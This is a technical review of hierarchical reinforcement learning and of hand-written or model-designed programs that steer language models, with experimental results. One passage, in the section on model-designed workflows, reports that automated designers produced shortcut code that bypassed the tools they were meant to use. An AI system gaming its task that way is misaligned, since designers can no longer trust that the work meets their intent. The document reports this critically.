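NP-hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of a problem, but typical instances may still be easy. The maps in the set-cover proof can encode any pattern of overlapping groups, whereas a map of a building has rooms, doors and long stretches of similar neighbouring squares. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Abel notes that the hardness results still allow efficient methods for a well-chosen subset of problems.

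The experiments by Jinnai, Abel and colleagues support this. On an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms, they found the best sets of up to four options within ten minutes by checking every possible set. The best options started close to the bottlenecks between rooms. A simple rule that places options at the states lying on the most shortest paths did nearly as well, especially when there were few options. The environments are tiny, so the results don't show how the rule would perform on a robot with cameras and many joints, but they do show that worst-case theorems are a poor guide to how hard the problem is in a small grid like this one.

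Even when the search is feasible, the amount of computation it takes matters. The approximation algorithms from the same paper take more computation than solving the MDP without any options, so Jinnai and colleagues recommend them as a standard for judging simpler methods, not as a way to plan.

### Reward doesn't identify a good structure

All these problems have a stated goal, such as fewer sweeps or a shorter random walk. The reward an agent earns after training isn't enough to define such a goal. Wan and Sutton point out that the best an agent can achieve is the same with any set of options as with primitive actions alone. A HAM that allows every action everywhere can therefore earn as much as one with carefully designed routines, and so can any other HAM that permits an optimal policy. Final reward can show that a structure rules out good behaviour, but it can't rank the structures that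 don't.

A structure is useful because it makes something easier, and researchers disagree about what it should make easier. Some look for options that lead to bottlenecks, and others for options that differ from one another, improve exploration or speed up planning. Klissarov and colleagues consider this variety of objectives one of the biggest challenges in the field, because it makes methods hard to compare. Jinnai and colleagues note that options that help planning may not help learning.

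Wan and Sutton show that when an agent has only one task and is penalized for each decision, the best option is the complete solution to that task. The agent chooses it once and never makes another decision, and the option is unlikely to help with other tasks. Learning from reward alone can lead to the opposite extreme. Klissarov and colleagues note that an agent that learns its options and can interrupt them freely may learn to end each one after a single step, which leaves it with no hierarchy.

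Several tasks together can show where an option should end. In an example from Wan and Sutton, an agent starts in the left of two rooms and must reach one of four goals in the right room. It can have only one option, so it can't store a separate solution for each goal. The best option takes it through the doorway and ends one square beyond. If the option ended in the doorway, the agent would need an extra decision to step right, whichever goal it had. If the option continued past that square, its next move would be wrong for some of the goals.

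The benefit of a structure may therefore become visible only over many tasks. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving a single task with a flat agent. Parr and Russell's program saved 8,730,000 steps on one maze. Testing 1,000 candidate programs for 270,000 steps each, as long as the HAMQ-learner took, would use 270,000,000 steps, so an agent would need 31 mazes with the same saving to break even. This estimate assumes that one of the candidates is as good as Parr and Russell's program and that a test on one maze is enough to identify it. If the agent has to test each candidate on ten mazes, it would need about 310 mazes to break even.

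### Upper levels that learn while lower levels change

An agent that learns a hierarchy usually has to learn several parts at once, and a change in one part changes the learning problem for the others. Suppose a robot's upper level chooses between an eastward and a southward routine for reaching a goal, and both routines are still learning. At first, the eastward routine handles obstacles badly and takes 40 steps, while the southward one takes 25, so the upper level learns to choose south. With practice, the eastward routine could reach the goal in 12 steps, but it gets little practice because the upper level rarely calls it. Even if it does improve, the upper level's estimate of it stays out of date until the agent tries east again.

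The levels of a HAM can also learn at the same time, but in HAMQ-learning the decision process stays the same while the estimates change. Between choice points the agent follows only the fixed program, so the reward it collects and the choice point it reaches next don't depend on anything it is still learning. If an upper level instead treats a whole routine as one action, the result of that action changes whenever the routine does.

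Experience replay makes the problem worse, because the stored steps come from older versions of the routines. For example, the agent might have chosen the eastward routine and got stuck behind an obstacle that the current version would go around. Klissarov and colleagues describe a correction that Nachum and others proposed in 2018. Before reusing a record, the agent replaces the stored upper-level choice with the one most likely to produce the recorded actions under the current routines.

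A similar cycle can affect an option's initiation set if the agent learns from experience where it can start the option. When the option fails from some state, the agent becomes less likely to start it there. It then collects less of the experience that would improve the option in that region, so the set of permitted starting states shrinks. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Bagaria and others identified this problem in 2023 and countered it with a bonus for starting an option where practice is most likely to improve it.

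The most direct remedy is to train the lower level first and keep it fixed while the upper level learns. This gives the upper level a stable problem, but the agent needs another way to decide what the lower-level routines should do, because it doesn't yet know how the upper level will use them. In a hand-written hierarchy, the programmer makes that decision.

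## Methods that learn the structure, and how far they get

If no programmer defines the subtasks, an agent has to infer them from what it observes. Final reward can't identify a good structure, so most methods use other evidence, such as narrow passages in the environment or the order of events in a successful run. All of these methods still depend on information a person supplies, and few experiments compare a learned structure with a hand-written one.

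### Bottlenecks between regions

An agent going from one room to another has to pass through the hallway between them, whatever it plans to do on the other side. Sutton and colleagues used this fact when they wrote their hallway options by hand. Bottleneck methods try to find the hallways automatically.

In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues describe an early method, published by McGovern and Barto in 2001, that scores each state by comparing successful runs with failed ones. The score is a product with one factor per run. For a successful run, the factor is the fraction of the run's steps spent in that state. For a failed run, it is one minus that fraction. A state therefore scores zero if any successful run missed it. Suppose an agent has two successful runs and 20 failed ones, each ten steps long. A doorway that it crossed once in each successful run and never in a failed one scores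 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The starting square, which appears once in every run, scores only about 0.0012 because each failed run multiplies its score by 0.9.

The agent has to reach the goal several times before it can use this method, so the method doesn't help it find the goal initially. Q-Cut, from Menache and others in 2002, works on a map of the environment instead. It gives each possible move a capacity equal to its transition probability, then looks for the set of moves with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate the start from the goal. A standard algorithm solves this in polynomial time. The option-selection problems that Jinnai and colleagues proved NP-hard are different because they require finding the shortcuts that would save the most planning, while Q-Cut only finds bottlenecks in the map.

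Şimşek and Barto proposed a third measure, betweenness, in 2008. A state's betweenness is the fraction of shortest paths between two states that pass through it, summed over all pairs of states. The simple rule that came close to the best options in Jinnai and colleagues' four-room grid used this kind of measure.

These methods need a list of states and the moves between them, which is impractical for a robot with cameras. Spectral methods use the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which states are connected. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every state. In two rooms joined by a doorway, one eigenvector has low numbers in one room and high numbers in the other. An agent can learn an option for crossing between the rooms by rewarding itself for each step that raises the number. Neural networks can approximate the eigenvectors from experience, so the agent doesn't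 need the list of states. Researchers have used such options in three-dimensional navigation and in Atari games.

Because bottlenecks depend on how the environment is connected and not on the reward, the same ones can be useful for many tasks. But Klissarov and colleagues point out that researchers generally don't understand how aiming for bottlenecks contributes to higher reward or faster planning. The door of a broom cupboard is a bottleneck, even if no task requires the agent to go inside. A bottleneck also gives the agent only a place to go. In Parr and Russell's maze, a method like this might find the intersections, but it wouldn't produce a routine for backing away from an obstacle.

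### Variables that change at different speeds

*Discovering Hierarchy in Reinforcement Learning with HEXQ* (Hengst, 2002) presents HEXQ, which orders the variables that describe a state by how often they change and builds one level of the hierarchy for each.

In the taxi task, the taxi's square changes with almost every move, the passenger's location changes only at a pickup or putdown, and the destination stays the same throughout an episode. The bottom level therefore deals with the taxi's square. Moves have the same effect wherever the passenger is, so the agent can learn about them once and ignore the other variables. The exceptions are Pickup and Putdown at the four marked squares, whose results depend on the passenger and the destination. HEXQ treats each such combination of state and action as an exit and makes reaching it a subtask. At the bottom level, the agent thus learns to drive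 to each marked square, which is what Navigate does in Dietterich's hand-written hierarchy.

HEXQ needs a person to describe the state as separate variables, and the agent must be able to reach every exit of a region with certainty from wherever it enters. The method would separate little in Parr and Russell's maze, because the robot's position matters to every subtask. *Model Approximation for HEXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hengst, 2004) added heuristics that build an approximate hierarchy, which can save time and memory in exchange for a somewhat worse solution.

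How often a variable changes is only indirect evidence of its role. A clock changes at every step but may affect nothing else. In *A Causal Approach to Hierarchical Decomposition of Factored MDPs*, Jonsson and Barto instead work out which variables influence which others, and create multi-step actions to change their values.

### Causes in a successful run

In *Automatic Discovery and Transfer of MAXQ Hierarchies* (2008), Mehta, Ray and colleagues also look for causes, but in the record of a single successful run. Their algorithm, HI-MAT, identifies which actions in the run made later ones possible, using a model of which variables each action depends on and which it changes. It then uses these links to group the actions into subtasks.

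In a successful taxi run, the final Putdown works because the passenger is in the taxi and the taxi is at the destination. An earlier Pickup put the passenger in the taxi, and the Pickup worked because earlier moves brought the taxi to the passenger's square. Grouping the actions by these links gives one subtask for fetching the passenger and another for delivering them. The model also shows which variables matter to each subtask, so the resulting MAXQ hierarchy can store its values in small tables.

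HI-MAT learns a hierarchy in one task to speed up learning in another. Mehta, Ray and colleagues (2011) report in *Automatic Discovery and Transfer of Task Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* that agents using the learned hierarchies learned the new task at a speed that compared favourably with that of agents using manually designed ones. This is one of the few direct comparisons with hand-made structure. But the agent had to solve the original task first, someone had to supply the causal model or a way to learn it, and the two tasks had to have the same causal structure.

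### Learning options by gradient

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) train options directly on reward, without looking for separate evidence of structure. A person specifies only the number of options. Each option has a policy and a probability of stopping in each state. As the agent gains experience, it adjusts both, along with its rule for choosing between options, by following the gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

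For the stopping probabilities, the adjustment depends on the advantage of the current option:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

The advantage of option o in state s is Q(s, o) − V(s), where Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with o and V(s) is the expected value of choosing an option afresh. The agent becomes more likely to stop the option in that state if the advantage is negative, and less likely if it is positive.

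Bacon and colleagues tested this in a four-room grid by moving the goal after 1,000 episodes. On average over 350 runs, the agent learned the original task about as fast as flat learners and recovered faster after the goal moved. Its options were more likely to stop near doorways, although the researchers hadn't identified doorways as useful. The experiment didn't compare these options with hand-written hallway options.

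In Atari games, the options tended to get shorter. When the agent always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) equals the highest Q-value, so no option can have a positive advantage. If two options have values of 10 and 9.8, the weaker one has an advantage of −0.2 and becomes more likely to stop, while the stronger one has an advantage of 0 and its stopping probability stays the same. The estimates fluctuate during learning, so each option is sometimes the weaker one, and nothing later lowers its stopping probability. Occasional random choices make V(s) slightly lower than the highest Q-value, but this gives the best option only a small positive advantage.

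An agent can solve any MDP with primitive actions alone, so it earns no extra reward for keeping its options long. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found that the probability of stopping an option quickly rose to 100% in their Atari experiments. Every option then lasted a single step, so the agent was in effect a flat learner with the added complexity of options.

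Their remedy is a deliberation cost, a penalty η that the agent receives whenever an option stops. They justify it by arguing that choosing an option takes computation, which ordinary rewards don't include. The agent then adjusts its stopping probabilities using A(s, o) + η. With η = 0.5, the weaker option in the example has −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent becomes less likely to stop it. The agent learns to stop an option only when A(s, o) is below −η.

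Longer options also spread the penalty over more steps. If an option has a 90% chance of continuing at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, the average penalty per step is about 0.11η, compared with η for an option that always stops after one step.

With the deliberation cost, the options lasted much longer in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of paths. They ended mainly at intersections, which is also where Parr and Russell's program lets the robot choose a direction. With the best settings, scores also rose from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 1,950 to 8,700 in Asterix. But the results depended heavily on η. Raising it from 0.025 to 0.030 reduced the Asterix score from 8,700 to 2,450, and in another game, Hero, the agent scored 0 at one setting, compared with 2,625 without a deliberation cost.

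Too high a penalty for switching options can produce the opposite failure, in which the agent runs the same option through most of the task, even where another would be better. Wan and Sutton pointed out that this may be the best solution when there is only one task.

Researchers are still looking for a good balance. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) propose a penalty for stopping the current option that grows with its advantage over the best alternative and is zero when another option is at least as good. The agent can't learn this penalty from reward, because the penalty can only reduce the total and the agent would set it to zero. Instead, the agent learns the penalty by matching it to the gap between the options' estimated values.

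Ammoura and colleagues compared this with a fixed cost and with one that shrinks the longer an option lasts. Each agent had four options and trained for 5,000 episodes in a four-room grid. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Cost of stopping an option | Average length of an option, in steps | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 1.7 | 33.0 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
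| Shrinks with the option's duration | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Gap between the option and the best alternative | 3.0 | 19.1 |

The agent with the longest options took by far the longest routes and switched to a different option only about once per episode. The best agent's options lasted three steps on average, so even they did far less than a hand-written option that takes the agent from anywhere in a room to a hallway. Ammoura and colleagues caution that the results don't show that the options specialised in recognisable tasks.

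Their method had a clearer advantage when the task changed. In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, they moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, their method succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for the fixed cost and 15% for the cost based on duration, although individual runs varied widely.

Wan and Sutton addressed the takeover problem by training on several tasks at once. Their agent had four primitive actions and two adjustable options, and it practised reaching 20 different goals in a four-room grid. It learned two options very similar to a hand-designed pair that travel through the rooms, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise, each stopping at the entrance to every room. In the best runs, a planner using the learned options could solve 16 new tasks with as little computation as with the hand-designed pair.

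The learned options scored slightly higher on the training objective because they sometimes detoured through the corners of a room, where most of the training goals were. But each run took 100 million training steps on a grid of about 100 squares, and people supplied the tasks and the number of options. With eight options instead of two, many runs produced sets that made planning much slower until the agent also learned where each option was worth considering.

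### Learning the machines of a HAM

An option needs only a policy and a stopping rule, whereas a HAM also needs machine states and transitions between them. Panov and Skrynnik (2018), in *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tried to learn the states and transitions as well. In their task, a mechanical arm with a magnet builds a tower of metal cubes. The arm can move one cell in any of four directions or switch its magnet on or off. The action that completes the tower earns a reward of 100, and every other action earns a tiny negative reward.

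The method first divides the environment's states into clusters, then searches for a separate machine for each cluster. In the experiment, a state's cluster depends on the height of the arm and whether the arm is holding a cube. A person chose these two features, so the agent doesn't discover the clusters for itself.

The method then generates candidate machines for each cluster. A person sets the maximum number of machine states and how many of each type are allowed. The program lists the possible arrangements and adds transitions according to fixed rules, such as that an action state may have only one way out and a choice state must have at least two. It rejects any machine with a state that can't be reached from the start or can't lead to a stop, and any machine that could loop through choice states.

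It tests the remaining machines one at a time. While the agent tries a candidate in one cluster, it uses a null HAM in every other cluster. If learning converges within a few iterations, the program keeps the candidate. Testing each cluster separately avoids trying every combination of machines, but a machine that works well with null HAMs may not work well with other learned machines.

The next stage applies Q-learning to the design of the machines. Panov and Skrynnik define an internal environment in which each state is a machine's structure and each action edits that structure, for example by adding a transition. After each edit, the agent runs the new machine in the real environment for several episodes, and the total reward becomes the reward for the edit. An invalid machine receives a large penalty. With enough practice on different tasks, the agent is supposed to learn which edits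 tend to lead to good machines, so that it can build suitable ones for new tasks.

This assigns a value to every edit, which an ordinary HAM learner can't do. But it has to run the machine again after each edit to get that value, so the work of testing remains. Limiting the machines' size and form keeps the number of candidates manageable.

Panov and Skrynnik trained on one task with three cubes and one with four, then tested on building a tower of five. One of the learned machines builds the tower on the left and moves to the right of the cubes. With the learned machines, the agent learned considerably faster than with standard Q-learning. But they acknowledge that their preliminary experiments didn't fully demonstrate the method. They used a simplified procedure to combine the best machines found during training, and they didn't compare the result with a HAM written by a person. The experiment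 shows that learned machines can help on a small task, but not that the complete method can replace a programmer.

### Learning machines that describe the task

Researchers have had more success with reward machines, which resemble HAMs but describe what the agent has to achieve instead of restricting what it can do. A reward machine is a finite state machine that tracks progress on the task by changing state when certain events happen, and it specifies the reward for each change. The agent has to learn entirely for itself how to bring those events about.

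In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let these machines call one another. In one of their tasks, set in a grid world called CraftWorld, the agent makes a book by making paper and leather in either order, then visiting one more location. Paper and leather each take two events in a particular order. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the book is finished and nothing before that, so its position on the grid isn't enough to predict the reward. Its position and the machine's state together are enough, much as a HAM needs both an environment state and a machine state.

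The machine for the book can call one machine for paper and another for leather, instead of spelling out every step for both orders in which they can be made. When an event matches the first step of the paper machine, the book machine suspends itself and puts the call on a stack. When the paper is finished, control returns to the book machine, which moves to its next state. If a single event could begin both paper and leather, a condition on the transition can prevent the two calls from starting at once. No machine may call itself, directly or through others.

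Events alone determine these calls. Suppose the agent decides to make paper but comes across the first item needed for leather. The machine moves into the leather routine, and the agent has to drop its plan and follow. In a HAM, the agent would choose which routine to run. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues name this as one of the two main differences from HAMs. The other is that HAMs don't specify rewards. They also note that there has been little work on learning HAMs and a great deal on learning reward machines.

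One likely reason is that reward machines are much easier to test. Unlike a HAM, a reward machine only has to classify sequences of events correctly, so a program can check a new version against recorded runs without the agent gathering more experience. The machine should accept every run that reached the goal, reject every run that ended in failure, and do neither for unfinished runs.

The learning method, LHRM, uses a logic-based program to find a machine that fits all the recorded runs. If a new run contradicts the current machine, LHRM adds the run to its examples and searches again. If no machine of the current size fits, it allows one more state. It learns the simplest tasks first, so that the machines for harder tasks can call the ones it has already learned.

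Hierarchy makes this search much faster. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy of reward machines has an equivalent flat machine, but the flat machine's size can grow exponentially with the number of levels. For a simple two-level task, fetching a bucket of milk, LHRM took 1.5 seconds to learn a hierarchical machine and 3.2 seconds to learn a flat one. Three other methods for learning flat machines took between 17 and 348 seconds. For the book task and two harder tasks, LHRM learned the hierarchical machines in a few minutes at most, while learning a useful flat machine was infeasible.

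The earlier machines also help the agent explore. In a grid with four rooms and pools of lava, an agent that explored with single actions needed 128 times as many episodes to collect successful runs of the milk task as one that used skills from simpler tasks. But the growing library can slow learning. When the researchers specified which machines each new task would need to call, LHRM learned five to seven times faster in CraftWorld, because it had fewer possible calls to consider.

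People still defined the events, such as reaching a particular kind of location, and built the detector that reports them. They also chose a set of tasks that could be built out of one another and specified how many levels each task needed. These choices contain much of the structure that LHRM appears to discover. For example, if nobody had defined an event for reaching the place where paper is made, the search could not have produced the paper machine.

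In a separate experiment, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared hand-written hierarchies with equivalent hand-written flat machines. Agents learned at about the same speed with both on the milk task, but faster with the hierarchies on harder tasks. This shows that the hierarchical form helps agents learn policies, but the experiment didn't compare learned machines with hand-written ones. The agents also learned each subtask separately, so their policies are at best recursively optimal and can have the same weaknesses as MAXQ's.

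### Subtasks from language models

A language model can propose a structure without searching for it. Its training text contains many descriptions of how people break tasks down, so it can suggest collecting wood before building a table without a single run in the environment. Klissarov and colleagues divide the ways of using such models to discover skills into four groups:

- The agent compares its current situation with a text description of a subtask, using numerical representations of both, and receives a reward when they match.
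- The model gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, which the agent uses as a reward.
- The model writes the reward function for a skill as computer code, and the agent learns the skill by reinforcement learning.
- The model acts as the policy itself and selects actions or skills.

In their assessment, text comparison and feedback mainly improve exploration, while reward code and direct control mainly help agents transfer what they know to new tasks.

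A good proposal could greatly reduce the number of steps needed to find a structure. Testing five proposals in Parr and Russell's maze would take 1.35 million steps, instead of the 270 million needed for 1,000 candidates. If one of the five were as good as the hand-written program, it would save more steps on a single maze than the testing took. Finding one that good is far from certain, and a model is more likely to propose a suitable hierarchy for a kitchen than for an environment that people have rarely written about. An agent that learns the proposed subtasks by reinforcement learning must also detect when it has completed each one, which may require the same kind of hand-made event detector that LHRM relies on.

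## Language models making the choices inside hand-written programs

A language model can also replace the learner in a HAM-style program. A person still writes the program, but it calls the model at each open decision instead of looking up learned values. Like ALisp's partial programs, these programs are often ordinary code, usually Python. Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2025) call this style "program-in-control" in *EnCompass*. The alternative is "LLM-in-control", where the model decides the whole sequence of steps. *PatchPilot* (2025) makes the same distinction for software repair, between "human-based" and "agent-based" planning.

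### A state machine for database questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, built state machines that steer a model through a task. One of them answers questions about a database by writing commands in SQL, the standard query language. It has six states:

- Init lists the tables in the database, without calling the model.
- Observe asks the model to inspect a table.
- Solve asks for a query that answers the question.
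- Verify asks the model to check the result and submit it if it is right.
- Error asks the model to explore the tables after a failed command.
- End stops the program.

Simple rules determine the next state from the database's reply. An error message leads to Error, successfully reading a table's columns leads to Solve, and a successful query leads to Verify.

Suppose the task is to list the name and grade of every high schooler. In Init, the program finds three tables: friend, highschooler and likes. In Observe, the model queries the columns of highschooler, and in Solve it selects the name and grade from that table. The query works, so the program moves to Verify, where the model checks the output and submits. If the model had typed the table's name as high_schoolers, the database would have returned an error. The program would then have moved to Error and prompted the model to look at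 the tables before trying again.

In a HAM's choice state, the agent picks the next machine state from a list. In these programs, the language model usually writes an action instead, and the program uses the result to pick the next machine state.

| | HAM | Program that calls a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Open decision | A choice state | A call to the model |
| Options | A short list of next machine states | Any text, unless the program checks it |
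| Information for the choice | The complete environment state | Whatever the program puts in the prompt |
| Source of good choices | Rewards from running the program | The model's earlier training and the programmer's instructions |
| Guarantee | Learning converges to the best completion | None about the model's choices |

A programmer can still restrict a language model to a list of options. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Wu and colleagues do this by replacing the model's output with the most similar valid action.

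The guarantee is harder to restore. A snapshot of a StateFlow run consists of the machine state and the full record of prompts, replies and results, much like a HAM's pair of machine state and environment state. But the record grows at every step, so the program hardly ever returns to the same snapshot, and a table of learned values would be useless. With prompting alone, a model that makes a bad choice will probably repeat it in later runs. The only certainty comes from the fixed part of the program, where Init always lists the tables before the model writes a query.

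Reward can still train the choices. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for a model that writes code repairs inside a fixed sequence of stages. This is closer to a HAM, but the HAMQ convergence theorem doesn't cover it because the training adjusts a neural network rather than separate table entries.

Wu and colleagues compared StateFlow with ReAct, a loop in which the model writes a thought, picks an action, receives the result and repeats. They also edited the ReAct prompt to demonstrate the better order of steps without enforcing it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded, on 1,034 database questions.

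| | GPT-3.5 success | GPT-3.5 cost | GPT-4 success | GPT-4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| ReAct, edited prompt | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

With GPT-3.5, StateFlow scored 13 points higher than ReAct. The edited prompt alone produced 7 of those points, so about half of the gain came from showing the model a good procedure. With GPT-4, the edited prompt didn't help, but the state machine still did. Removing the Observe state lowered GPT-3.5's score by about six points, removing Error lowered it by about five, and removing Verify lowered it by only 1.5.

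StateFlow saves money mostly because its prompts are shorter, since it and ReAct needed almost the same number of steps. ReAct sends a prompt of 2,043 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) at every turn, while StateFlow's longest instruction has 400. This advantage depends on how providers charge for repeated text. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that running a workflow as one continuous conversation can be much cheaper than splitting it among several agents, because the system can reuse its earlier computation.

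### Repairing software in fixed stages

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to a larger task. Its program receives a bug report and a code repository and must produce a patch, a code change that fixes the bug.

It first narrows down where the bug is. The program gives the model only the names of files and folders, and the model lists the suspicious files. The program adds files whose text resembles the bug report and keeps the top three. It then gives the model the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and the model picks the relevant ones. Finally, the model reads the full code of those classes and functions and marks the places to edit. The program runs this last step four times in case one answer is wrong.

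For each of the four answers, the model writes ten patches, making 40 in all. It also writes up to 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs these tests on the original code, discards any that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It then runs the repository's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. If any of those also pass the new test, it drops the others. Finally, it submits the remaining patch that the model wrote most often.

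The program runs fixed stages, so the model never decides what to do next. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the program repaired 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test set, at an average cost of $0.70 each. That was the best result of any open-source system at the time. Among agents that chose their own steps with the same model, AutoCodeRover-v2 repaired 92 bugs and Moatless repaired 74, though Moatless cost $0.14 per bug. MentatBot, a commercial agent that also used GPT-4o, repaired 114.

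Much of the program's value comes from how it handles unreliable steps. The model wrote a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 problems, but the developers' own fix passed the test in only 94 of those cases. A program that rejected every patch that failed its new test would have thrown away good patches. Xia and colleagues' program applies the existing tests first, and ignores the new test if no patch passes it.

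The fixed order also has a drawback. If the first stage picks the wrong files, the program can't go back and look again after the patches fail, as an agent that chose its own steps could.

### The same model with and without fixed steps

Comparisons between finished products combine the effects of the workflow, the model, the tools and the number of attempts. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how accuracy and cost change when the workflow varies but the base model, tools, step limits and scoring stay the same.

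*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems on 19 tasks, all using DeepSeek-V3.1. The first follows a fixed workflow written for each task. The second is a ReAct loop that has the same tools but chooses its own steps. The third has no tools and answers in a single call.

| | Fixed workflow | ReAct loop | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
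| Average score, all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Average cost per 100 questions | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |
| Questions about financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Applying tax rules | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Looking up facts in a table about penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The loop often failed because the model called a tool incorrectly, an error that a fixed workflow mostly prevents. But the loop scored higher on seven tasks, and fixed steps can make the model perform worse. On the penguin questions, it was nearly always right when it simply read the table, but much less accurate when the job was divided into steps.

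Kumar and colleagues spent about six weeks building and tuning the systems by hand, but the loop in this comparison used a default prompt. When they also tuned the single-call prompts, the average rose from 0.47 to 0.56, largely because of instructions that suggested a procedure. As in the HAM experiments, part of the advantage comes from the programmer's knowledge of the task, and some of that knowledge can go into a prompt instead of a program.

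In a study of factory scheduling, fixed roles reduced coding errors but not formulation errors. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) tested three language models on turning a scheduling problem into a mathematical formulation and then into working code. A multi-agent workflow, with a separate agent for the formulation, got both right in 59.3% of runs, compared with 33.3% for a single agent and 14.8% for a direct call. The workflow and the single agent produced a correct formulation equally often, about 78% of the time, so the whole difference between them came from coding errors. The workflow used 66% more tokens than the single agent and took 43% longer.

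*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) describes a case where extra structure had no benefit. With the same model, Anthropic's Opus 5, a simple loop of writing and review completed the same files as a multi-agent workflow for about 40% of the cost, though this compares only one run of each. The loop also had some structure, and another version in which software enforced the loop's rules cost less than one where agents only had written guidance.

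### Searching over the open choices

A program that calls a model once at each open decision is stuck with the answer. Li and colleagues' EnCompass, a Python library, lets it try several. The programmer marks each unreliable step with a branch point and records a score afterwards. A simplified version of their example translates a program from one language to another:

```python
def translate_all(source):
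    for function in source:
        branchpoint()                      # OPEN: which translation?
        result = ask_model(function)
        record_score(run_tests(result))
```

At each branch point, the library saves the program's position and the values of all its variables, which together play the same role as a HAM's choice point. The library can then return to a saved point, call the model again, and follow the new answer. It searches the resulting tree of possible runs for the one with the highest score.

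The programmer can change the search method without rewriting the program. Running the whole program many times and keeping the best result needs only one branch point, at the start. Beam search instead keeps a few of the best partial runs, extends each in several ways, and again keeps the best few. This stops an early mistake from spoiling a whole run and leaves alternatives if the leading run goes wrong later.

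Li and colleagues tested this on a program that translates Java repositories into Python. Beam search over both files and individual functions did better than simpler methods at roughly equal cost, between $13.50 and $39 per repository. Caltech, where one of the researchers works, reports that it raised accuracy from 15% to 40%. Accuracy here means how often the Python output matched the Java output on test inputs that the model had generated, so it may miss some errors. Adding the search took 75 new lines of code with the library and 423 without it, because in plain Python the programmers had to turn the translator into an explicit state machine, which was hard to read.

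This resembles planning more than HAMQ-learning, because the search finds a good run for one repository but its results don't improve the choices for the next. The search also requires an environment whose state the program can copy and restore. Li and colleagues used the version-control system Git to do this for code, but a robot in a maze can't be returned to an earlier square that way. Finally, the search depends on useful intermediate scores, which the programmer still has to design.

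### Workflows that a model designs

People have also tried to automate the programmer's part. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides the problem into three parts: the set of workflows to search, the method for searching it, and the test that scores each candidate. In the paper's method, Meta Agent Search, a language model writes new workflows as code, guided by an archive of earlier ones.

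*AFlow* (2024) stores the workflows it has tried in a tree. In each round, it selects a promising workflow, asks a model to change its prompts or steps, runs the new version and records the score. The original template stays available for selection, so the search can restart from there if it gets stuck. *HierFlow* (2026) splits the search into two levels, one that divides the task into subtasks and one that looks for a workflow for each.

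A language model can rewrite several parts of a program in one edit, so it can improve a program even when no single change would help. But the search still has to run every candidate. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts the cost of one AFlow search, with up to 20 rounds, at about $44. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a fixed workflow saved just under a cent per question compared with a ReAct loop. At that rate, a $44 search would pay for itself after about 4,600 questions, if it found a workflow as good as theirs.

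A language model might design a better program structure than a person does. Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeatedly edit workflows for eight tasks. The hand-written workflows averaged 0.55, those the model built from the hand-written tools averaged 0.69, and those it built with learned tools averaged 0.76. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which automatically designed structure clearly beats a person's.

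The result looks better than it is for two reasons. Kumar and colleagues chose the best of five rounds using the same data on which they report scores. For three of the tasks, the automatic methods also produced ordinary Python that solved the problems by search, without a language model. Most of these shortcuts worked on new questions, but they bypassed the tools that the designers had meant the program to use. On three reasoning tasks where no such shortcut appeared, the learned workflows averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for hand-written workflows with the same tools.

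### What changed in the ARC-AGI-3 tests

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed a much larger gap between two setups. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

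The adapted setup was a "provider adapter" (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains what this does, using results for the previous model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to $17,000. With the reasoning setting at "none", the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, which suggests that the longer record of the game mattered as well as the hidden reasoning.

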